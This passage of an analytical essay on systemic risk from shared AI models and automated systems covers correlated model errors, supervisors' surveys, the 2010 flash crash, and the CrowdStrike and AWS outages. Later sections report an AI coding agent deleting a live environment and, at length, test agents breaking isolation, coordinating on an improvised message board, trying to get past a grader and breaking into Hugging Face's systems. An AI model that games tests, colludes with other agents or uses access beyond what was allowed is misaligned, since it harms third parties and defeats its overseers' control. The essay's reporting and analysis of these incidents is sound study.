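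A bank can prepare for an outage at its AI provider by keeping a contract with a second provider. This helps less when the first provider's model gives a wrong answer, because the second provider's model may give the same wrong answer.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Widespread use of one model can do harm even when the model is working and is better than what it replaced. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) by considering two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human assessors or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the assessors, and each firm is better off using it whatever the other does. Yet in some cases the two firms together make worse hires when both use the algorithm than when both use their assessors.

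A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding while the others are equally ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's assessors rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's, while the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. She comes last in any ranking that doesn't put her first.

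| Method | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use assessors | 42% | 84% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other uses assessors | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with assessors | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

With two sets of assessors, both firms overlook her only if both sets make a mistake, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both firms use the algorithm, a single mistake makes them both overlook her, which happens 20% of the time. A firm still gains by switching to the algorithm. If its rival uses assessors, switching raises its chance of hiring her from 42% to 56%, and if its rival uses the algorithm, from 36% to 40%. So both switch, and each has a 40% chance of hiring her instead of 42%.

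The two firms together do best when only one uses the algorithm, but the firm that keeps its assessors has a reason to give them up. Competition alone may therefore not preserve a variety of methods.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, an algorithm that recognised the applicant more than 84% of the time would beat two sets of assessors even if both firms used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. Both firms carry on as usual, with no cascade or breakdown, and an inspector who compared the algorithm with either firm's assessors would recommend it.

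### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different developers restores variety only if their models err in different ways. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In the data from one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

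The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so its practical effect also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose a bank uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, they give the same wrong answer in about 0.3% of cases. If half of each model's errors fall on the same cases, and the models agree on 60% of those, that rises to 3%, and the check misses about nine times as many errors.

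Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A question with one tempting wrong answer would mislead many people in the same way, even if they had learned from different books. The figure alone therefore can't show how much of the similarity comes from shared training data or methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models that shared a developer or an architecture (the network's internal design). But larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Its results also indicated that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If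 that trend continues, switching to a rival developer will offer less protection against shared errors, although better models will also make fewer mistakes. Both studies predate the models released in 2026, so agreement could now be higher or lower.

These findings come from test questions with correct answers, so they are compatible with the result of *Ex Machina*, where identical copies of a model disagreed because they had to guess what other investors would do. A shared model might therefore lead many banks to misjudge the same borrower without making them all sell on the same day.

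### What supervisors cannot see

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body responsible for watching the financial system as a whole. They began with five familiar sources of systemic risk in finance:

- liquidity mismatches, as when a bank promises repayment on demand but has lent the money for years
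- common exposures, where many institutions would lose money from the same event
- interconnectedness
- a lack of substitutes for an important institution or service
- leverage, which means investing with borrowed money

They then ranked the features of AI that could make these worse. Difficulty of monitoring came first, followed by concentration among providers and the use of similar models. Excessive trust came fourth, because a system that performs well in good times can encourage people to take more risk and check less. Speed was fifth. (The ranking appears in a summary that Google's NotebookLM drafted and the committee's authors then edited heavily.)

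Surveys of providers would not reveal the danger that users might all abandon an AI system at once, which could do more damage than the flaw that prompted them to leave. This could happen when nobody understands how the system reaches its decisions, because users who discover a flaw can't tell how far it extends.

The ranking is the judgement of four experts, who didn't estimate how much each feature adds to the risk. They worry about monitoring because the main companies developing AI are outside the authority of financial supervisors. A supervisor can ask a bank which model it uses, but may not be able to examine the model itself or find out who else relies on it. Banks can't always provide the missing information either. In the UK survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because someone else had built it.

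Cecchetti and colleagues also write of "unknown (and unknowable)" risks to society at large. A lack of access is evidence only that the risks are unknown. Legislators could give supervisors the power to inspect AI companies, which would reveal some of them. The evidence therefore fits the claim that no single actor can forecast these failures *with the information it has*, but offers little support for the stronger claim that forecasting is impossible.

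The committee also warns that supervisors may not be watching the uses of AI most likely to cause systemic trouble. It gives the example of an AI system that runs an energy grid or a telecommunications network, whose failure could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms and quickly become a financial crisis. A survey of banks would miss this dependence because the AI belongs to another industry.

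The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs, included market concentration among its systemic risks and warned that a flaw in a widely used system could cause simultaneous failures in sectors such as finance and healthcare. The 2026 edition's chapter on systemic risks concentrates on labour markets and human autonomy. It uses "systemic" to mean effects across society, such as unemployment, which need not involve a failure spreading between organisations. The chapter therefore can't serve as an expert assessment of cascading failures, though the change of subject is no reason to think the danger from shared systems has shrunk.

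### Barr on similar models and faster bank runs

Barr set out a more specific argument in Milan on 16 November 2026. The Federal Reserve's page for the speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), opens with his remark that it was the fourth speech he had devoted entirely to AI in a year.

His argument about trading starts from the small number of models available. Traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data may respond to news in similar ways. A flaw in those models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. Barr had made a similar point in February 2025, when he warned that agents told to maximise profit might settle on the same strategies, as regreport.info reported in *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). The exception Hansen and Lee found, in which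 language models told to maximise profit could be induced to herd, supports part of this argument.

Barr's argument about deposits concerns ordinary customers, who until now have had to order each transfer themselves. An AI agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, a bank run could unfold in minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash or for regulators to step in (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026).

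How dangerous this is depends on how much money agents control and how alike they are. Suppose that a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits within an hour, and that agents manage 20% of deposits, divided equally among four models. If a false rumour leads only one model's agents to withdraw, 5% of deposits leave and the bank survives. If it leads all the agents to withdraw, the bank runs out of cash. The same happens if only one model's agents react to the rumour, but their withdrawals prompt the other agents to withdraw too. Using dissimilar models would prevent the common-mode failure in this example but not the cascade.

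Barr did not estimate either quantity. Fast runs don't require AI. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. Agents would shorten runs that already take hours, which matters most if the authorities' existing tools work in hours but not in minutes.

Barr reported one new fact, that large banks had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not confirm that the customers had authorised them. This shows that agents already operate between customers and banks, but not that they are moving deposits on a large scale. Infobae notes that Barr named no banks and gave no number of incidents. He was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve Board.

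### What the Federal Reserve's contacts were worried about

Three days before Barr's speech, the Federal Reserve published its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. In a survey for the report, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, but most of the concern was about something other than the issue Barr raised.

The survey had 23 respondents, according to *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (Mint, 2026), so 87% means 20 people. In the spring, 10 of 20 respondents named AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and the survey's results do not represent the views of the Board. Even if the 23 were a random sample of such professionals, the true share could be anywhere from about 66% to 97%.

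Infobae's *Casi nueve de cada diez consultados por la Reserva Federal* (2026) describes three concerns behind the answers:

- **Share prices.** AI companies might earn less than investors expect, which could set off a fall in the stock market.
- **Cyberattacks.** Sophisticated state attackers might strike, or advanced AI models might themselves cause damage.
- **Financing.** AI companies have paid for their expansion through complicated arrangements that could hide losses.

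The fear about share prices has little to do with AI-mediated interconnection, because a collapse in the value of AI companies could hurt pension funds and lenders even if none of them used AI. This was the dominant concern a year earlier, when 30% of contacts named AI and chiefly meant that enthusiasm for it had driven up stocks, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). Cyberattacks are more relevant, since an attacker could exploit software that many banks share. They had their own category in the 2026 survey, and 43% of respondents named it, compared with 20% in the spring.

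Financing also connects firms. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing infrastructure in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Chipmakers and large cloud companies also invest in smaller AI firms, which use the money to buy chips or computing capacity from the same investors. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's report on the need to monitor these "complex interlinkages" closely. They create ordinary financial systemic risk, which could combine with dependence on shared models. If a large AI provider went bankrupt, its lenders would lose money and its customers might lose the model they worked with.

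Mint notes that the Federal Reserve's report raises the possibility that similar trading models could act in unison and make markets more volatile in a crisis. The 87% figure doesn't measure how many respondents share that concern.

The survey also does not measure how likely these events are. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that such conversations identify events that, "should they occur, would be of greatest concern", so a respondent could reasonably name one they thought very improbable. The rise from 50% to 87% therefore shows that concern grew, and a year of news about AI investment and cyberattacks may explain some of the increase.

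Surveys of adoption and suppliers measure who is exposed to whom, but they don't measure the chance that a dependent fails when the unit it relies on does, which is *p* in the cascade calculation. Even a perfect list of every provider's customers would give only the number of dependents. To estimate *p*, a supervisor needs to know how many customers stop working when a provider fails and how many switch to a backup. Firms can learn this only from actual failures or from exercises that simulate them.

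## Failures of automated markets and shared digital infrastructure

Past failures show some of what surveys of suppliers miss. It helps to compare them by asking what linked the parts, how fast the trouble spread, who could see it, who stopped it, and whether anyone had foreseen it. The best-documented cases are a stock market crash in 2010, a faulty security update in 2024 and a cloud outage in 2025. Ordinary software caused the damage in all three, so they are better evidence about automation and shared dependence than about modern AI.

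### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned shares and was selling the contracts to protect itself in case share prices fell further. It had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

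The standard account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly and hold little for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures and the main fund that tracks the same index each lost about 3%.

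High-frequency traders then began selling the contracts to one another. FOW's trade-press summary, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, reports that the regulators' staff call this a "hot potato" effect. In about fifteen seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

This mattered because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. Suppose lasting buyers purchase 1,000 contracts in one minute. The program then sells about 90 in the next. If fast traders pass each of those 1,000 contracts on until it has changed hands ten times, volume is 10,000 and the program sells about 900, although there are no more lasting buyers than before. One of the staff's lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), was that high volume does not reliably indicate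 that a market can absorb large orders.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. Under a rule for such moments, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs this market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in individual shares was most disrupted after that pause. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had withdrawn, so some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to be used. Some shares traded for a penny, and one trade in Sotheby's was made at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

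### Who could see the crash coming

In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010) described how he and his SEC colleagues had investigated the crash. Offers to buy the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. But offers within about 0.1% of the current price stayed stable through most of the afternoon, so the market would have looked healthy to a trader who watched only those.

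The traders couldn't have seen the full decline because the CME published offers for only ten price steps on each side and didn't reveal who had made them. The CME itself held the complete list, which showed the E-mini's weakness, but it didn't have the equivalent data for shares. Shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats, and Berman's team needed three months to assemble the records. The regulators could therefore explain the crash afterwards, but they couldn't have watched it happen across both markets.

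During the crash, traders doubted the prices on their screens. From 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The delay wasn't the main problem for most firms that Berman's team interviewed, because they used faster private feeds. They told the team that they stopped trading either because prices were moving so fast that they suspected a data error or because they had hit their own risk limits. Shares of Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, were down 23% at one point. Berman calculated that some $25 million of purchases could have halted the fall, but nobody made them, and a minute later the shares were down 36%.

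Each firm had a sensible reason to withdraw, but together they removed the buyers everyone was counting on. This was a fairly clear example of joint failure, and it spread within minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff treated the fund company's order as the trigger. Berman admitted that this explanation had a difficulty, because the program sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. He answered that the order did its harm indirectly, by changing how others traded over several minutes. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

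The most careful study of the fast traders is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from over 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but held only small positions. They called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 a day, Market Makers.

The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net during the four days. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other such investors wanted to buy. The fast traders could absorb only a fraction of these, and most of the rest went to traders who were probably arbitrageurs. The High Frequency Traders also sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as the price fell further.

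Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the Market Makers. A regulator who had tested one of the High Frequency Traders for abnormal behaviour that afternoon would probably have found none. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues had gone further, stating that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

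Other researchers disagree about the order itself. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program never submitted orders priced to execute at once, which would make it an unlikely cause. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were of a type that executes at once. They also suggested that the link between futures and shares may have broken down during the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported unusual order patterns in the hours before the crash. But they studied a day already known to have had a crash, which risks the selection error that Boettiger and Hastings described.

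In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as "spoofing". They alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected such orders, because their data covered only completed trades.

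After fifteen years of debate, participants still disagree about how much each factor mattered, but they largely agree that falling prices and the loss of buyers reinforced each other.

### What the five-second pause proves

The CME's rule is a circuit breaker, which automatically halts or slows activity when a set limit is crossed. It was designed for cases where a chain of automatic sell orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. The pause began without anyone at the CME having to recognise a crash or decide to act. While it lasted, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Its computers then set a new price by auction.

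Slides by CFTC and SEC (2010) place the start of the rebound at this pause. It is plausible that the pause caused the rebound, since five seconds is a long time for a trading program and enough for new buyers to appear. But this was a single event, with no comparable market that lacked a pause, and prices might have turned anyway when they became low enough. The market also remained weak. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders near the current price did not, according to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, published by a futures industry association. Experts who advised the regulators thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds might be too short after important news.

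The pause also covered only one market. Share trading had market-wide emergency halts, but they were not triggered that day. Many firms had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. The E-mini, which had one exchange with authority over every trade, recovered first.

### Price jumps too fast for people

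The flash crash took minutes, but some price jumps are over before a person can react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 such jumps in American shares between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds.

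Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of price jumps changed when the jumps lasted less than about one second. They took this as a sign that markets shift at that timescale from interaction between people and machines to interaction among machines alone. They proposed that many trading programs choosing among few strategies end up acting alike, which pushes prices sharply up or down.

Their data didn't identify the traders, so they inferred interaction between machines from speed. Critics pointed out that a single order, even one placed by hand, can produce the same pattern. If a trader sells a large block at whatever price is available, the order uses up the highest bid, then the next, and the price can tick down ten times in a few milliseconds. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed such jumps mainly on market rules, and particularly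 on a type of order that can hit several exchanges at once. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the similar events they examined.

The criticism weakens the count as evidence that machines were reacting to one another, but it doesn't change how fast the jumps were. No person can stop a jump that lasts under a second, whatever its cause, so any control has to be in place beforehand.

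### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a small file of new detection rules to customers' Windows machines, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The affected machines included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

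CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a mismatch between the new type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the software that read the rules, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never checked it. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. When the software tried to check that value, it read memory that it shouldn't have. This crashed Windows because the software ran in the innermost part of the operating system.

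This was a common-mode failure. An airline's computers failed along with a hospital's because both ran the same software, not because one machine's crash caused another's. Customers could not have protected themselves by being cautious. Some had chosen to run older versions of the software until others had tried the new one, but that setting did not apply to rule files. CrowdStrike sent the file to everybody without trying it on a small group first.

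Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but the others couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction. In many cases someone had to restart the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online. The common-mode failure also started a smaller cascade inside one customer, Delta Air Lines, which cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking system could not work through the backlog of changes.

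Nobody had foreseen this crash, but a test with a specific value in the 21st field would have revealed it. A similar failure had occurred in April 2010, when a faulty update from McAfee, another security company, disabled Windows computers around the world.

### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a very different failure in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's own summary, it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

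The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its internet address in a directory, which automated software keeps current. Amazon ran three copies of this software so that updates would continue if one failed. That night one copy fell far behind. Another applied a newer set of addresses and began deleting old sets. The slow copy then overwrote the new set with its old one, which the second copy deleted as out of date. This left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty, and the software could not repair it. The accident fits Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new kinds of accident, because it could not have happened with only one copy running.

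Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the trouble had already moved on in three steps:

1. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers relies on DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines. While the database was unreachable, its records of them expired.
2. When the database returned, the system tried to renew all the records at once. It took so long that the renewals timed out and joined the queue again. Customers could not start new servers. Engineers had no established procedure for this state, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.
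3. New servers then started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks judged some of them faulty and removed working capacity, until engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

Customers lost access to services including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the websites of some British banks. Most of these services depended on the same region but had no direct connection with one another.

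At each step, automation did roughly what its designers intended, but in circumstances they had not planned for. The first fault lasted about two and a half hours, and its consequences lasted another twelve. Recovery took Amazon's engineers most of a day, even though they could see and control every part of the chain, which few participants in a market can do. The timing hazard in the updating software had gone unnoticed, but earlier outages had shown that a failure in this region would spread widely.

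### The outage linked to Kiro

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically an engineer's overly broad access permissions, and called an AI tool's involvement a coincidence. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It also said that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to review their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review such access to live systems.

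*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites the outage as a case where an AI system was "working as designed" and the disruption came after deployment. This description leaves out the system's faulty permissions, which did not work as designed.

The two explanations are compatible. The permissions explain why a deletion could take effect, and the agent's choice would explain the attempt. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but an engineer fixing a routine bug might not have considered deleting everything. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation based on permissions, and it has published nothing about this incident as detailed as its summary of the October outage.

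Either way, the incident is weak evidence for the general claim. It stayed within one company, one service and one region, so it does little to show that connected organisations can fail together, and Amazon could correct both the permissions and the review process. It is better evidence that an agent with wide access can do damage.

### Chains that begin with a flood or a storm

Digital systems also fail together because of physical events. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, collected such cases with the UN's disaster-risk office and the university Sciences Po in *When digital systems fail* (2026). The publication focuses on unintentional disruptions, which its expert contributors believe get less attention than cyberattacks.

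Some of its cases show how much can depend on a single facility or cable. A fire at a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 disrupted about 3.6 million websites. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption destroyed 80 kilometres of the only submarine cable linking Tonga with the rest of the world. The nearest repair ship was over 4,200 kilometres away, and the country lost its connection for five weeks. The cable between Tonga's own islands took another eighteen months to repair.

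Other failures spread from one sector to another. In 2025 the Spanish grid suddenly lost 15 gigawatts, and the blackout took down telephone and internet services across Spain and Portugal. Its effects reached Morocco and remote villages in Greenland. In UN News' *UN leads call to prepare ‘for when digital systems fail’*, Kamal Kishore, who heads the UN's disaster-risk office, says that most telephone towers have about nine hours of backup power and that when they stop, cash machines usually stop too.

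The ITU report also states that secondary effects cause up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards, and that the number of people affected can be up to ten times the number first exposed. These may be the same finding stated twice, because if 89% of disruptions are secondary, the total is about nine times the direct damage. The report takes the numbers from research on storms and floods, and the title of the study it cites refers to cascades multiplying the risk by five, so "up to" probably marks the top of a range.

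Much of the report describes three invented scenarios: a solar storm, a heatwave and the rupture of several submarine cables. In the heatwave, data centres overheat, electricity runs short and telephone masts lose their cooling, but no single problem is severe enough for its operator to declare an emergency. On the sixth day the authorities try to send a public warning, but the warning system depends on the same overheated equipment. Nobody had consulted a health authority when patient records were moved to one of the data centres, so it discovers that it relied on the centre only when it loses access to the records.

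The contributors say the scenarios are "not exercises in forecasting" and that the numbers in them are illustrative. The report has had no formal peer review. Kishore went further than the report, telling UN News that a digital disaster was a matter of when, not if. All three scenarios start from physical hazards, and AI appears in the report mainly as a reason more data centres are being built.

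The scenarios are more useful for showing who could have known about the risks beforehand. In all three, somebody had published the relevant warning, but there was no way to turn it into joint action. This is partly because the contributors wrote the stories that way, so it isn't an independent finding. But it matches the European heatwave of 2003, which the ITU report also describes. Temperature forecasts were largely accurate, and more than 70,000 people died because the authorities had not worked out the consequences or prepared for them.

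### Quick to stop, slower to repair

These failures support the claim that linked systems can fail together. They spread across organisations and surprised the people who ran the systems. Airlines could not inspect CrowdStrike's file, and no trader could see the whole market.

They are poor evidence that nobody can control such failures. In the three main cases, a single organisation took the first effective step.

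| Failure | First effective step | Time from the start to that step | Time from the start to near-complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | The CME's automatic pause | 13 minutes | 36 minutes |
| CrowdStrike update | The company withdrew the file | 78 minutes | 10 days |
| AWS outage | Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours |

So many customers depended on CrowdStrike and Amazon that one mistake at either company could affect many of them, but this concentration also meant that one company could find and correct the mistake. Share trading in 2010 was divided among exchanges, so no single exchange could cause or stop a market-wide collapse by itself.

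The last two columns measure different kinds of control. CrowdStrike could recall its file in little over an hour but couldn't restart its customers' computers. Amazon's engineers spent far longer dealing with the consequences of the original fault than repairing it. The flash crash was the easiest to reverse. Missed operations and grounded flights can't be undone, but the crash's damage consisted mostly of wrong prices and recorded trades, which exchanges can cancel.

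People had generally foreseen the kind of failure but not the date or the particular fault. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee after the flash crash that extreme events "occur regularly" in financial markets and that exchanges needed safeguards designed for them. CrowdStrike's miscount and Amazon's timing hazard could both have been found in advance. These cases therefore fit the weakest sense of "cannot forecast", that nobody had done it yet, and sometimes the middle one, that the people at risk lacked the information.

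Modern AI could make such failures harder or easier to fix. Engineers traced CrowdStrike's fault to a mismatch in the number of input fields, but a model's misjudgment cannot be traced to a single faulty line of code. A company can often restore an earlier version of a model, though, as it can with other software. The three main failures do not show which effect is larger.

### Failures that leave no record

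All of these cases became known because they grew large. A fault caught in the first minute rarely gets an official inquiry, so a list of famous failures overstates how often faults spread and understates how often safeguards work. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's stock if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Berman reported in October 2010 that this had happened in about a dozen stocks over a few months. Few people remember these pauses, and nobody can tell how many of the price moves would have become serious without them.

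Johnson and colleagues' count is a rare exception because it includes small events as well as large ones. They counted thousands of sudden jumps over five years, a period with only one market-wide flash crash. If the critics are right that most jumps came from single large orders, many did not start a cascade. The count therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a cascade will spread, but it does show that treating the flash crash as typical would be misleading.

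The record can also make the danger look smaller than it is. Investigators can explain an outage more easily when one company owns the failed system and keeps good logs. A slow failure that spans many organisations may have no starting time and nobody to write the report. This could happen in the invented welfare case, where each office trusts another's mistaken flag.

Companies also decide much of what becomes public. The outage linked to Kiro happened in December 2025, and most people learned of it from a newspaper two months later. If its effects were as small as Amazon says, similar incidents at other companies could easily have left no public record.

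## Unplanned joint behaviour by AI agents in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published a detailed account of how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. It also let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. Unlike the software in the earlier outages, these agents chose their own actions, and they found a way to work together that nobody had planned.

### How isolated agents found one another

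The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task describes a flaw in a program, and an agent passes if it uses that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI uses the test to measure a model's hacking skills, so it had switched off safeguards that protect the versions it sells. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

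Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But all of them could download software from one internal store, where any agent could create folders that the others could see. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% took part.

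The agents that discussed tasks on the board were mostly working on ones that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks fell into this group, and that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed. On average, each came up nearly 50 times as often as each of the other tasks.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They could have passed by submitting those strings, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its string. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

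### The attack of 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were looking for records of earlier test runs there that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its production systems, gain administrator rights over parts of them and copy four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

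Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, whereas early coverage, such as that in Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers to the test. The two aims overlapped. When the researchers had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found an interest in the grader in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89.

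Hugging Face detected the attack but didn't know who was behind it. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said that it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI providers' safety filters hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face therefore analysed its logs with a freely available model on its own computers. A company that depended entirely on those providers' models would have had to investigate without AI help.

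OpenAI owned the agents but didn't know they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, agents tampering with OpenAI's infrastructure set off an alarm. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. From 11 to 20 July, no organisation knew both that someone had broken into Hugging Face and whose agents had done it.

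### A group effect or many copies of one model?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, so they could have behaved similarly because of shared dispositions, without influencing one another much.

Agents repeatedly created message boards, which suggests a shared disposition to do so. They had built one in May and were using one again in late June. OpenAI wiped the June board on 6 July by replacing the software store, and by 8 July agents had created two more, about five hours apart. The agent that created the second, which became the main board, didn't know about the first.

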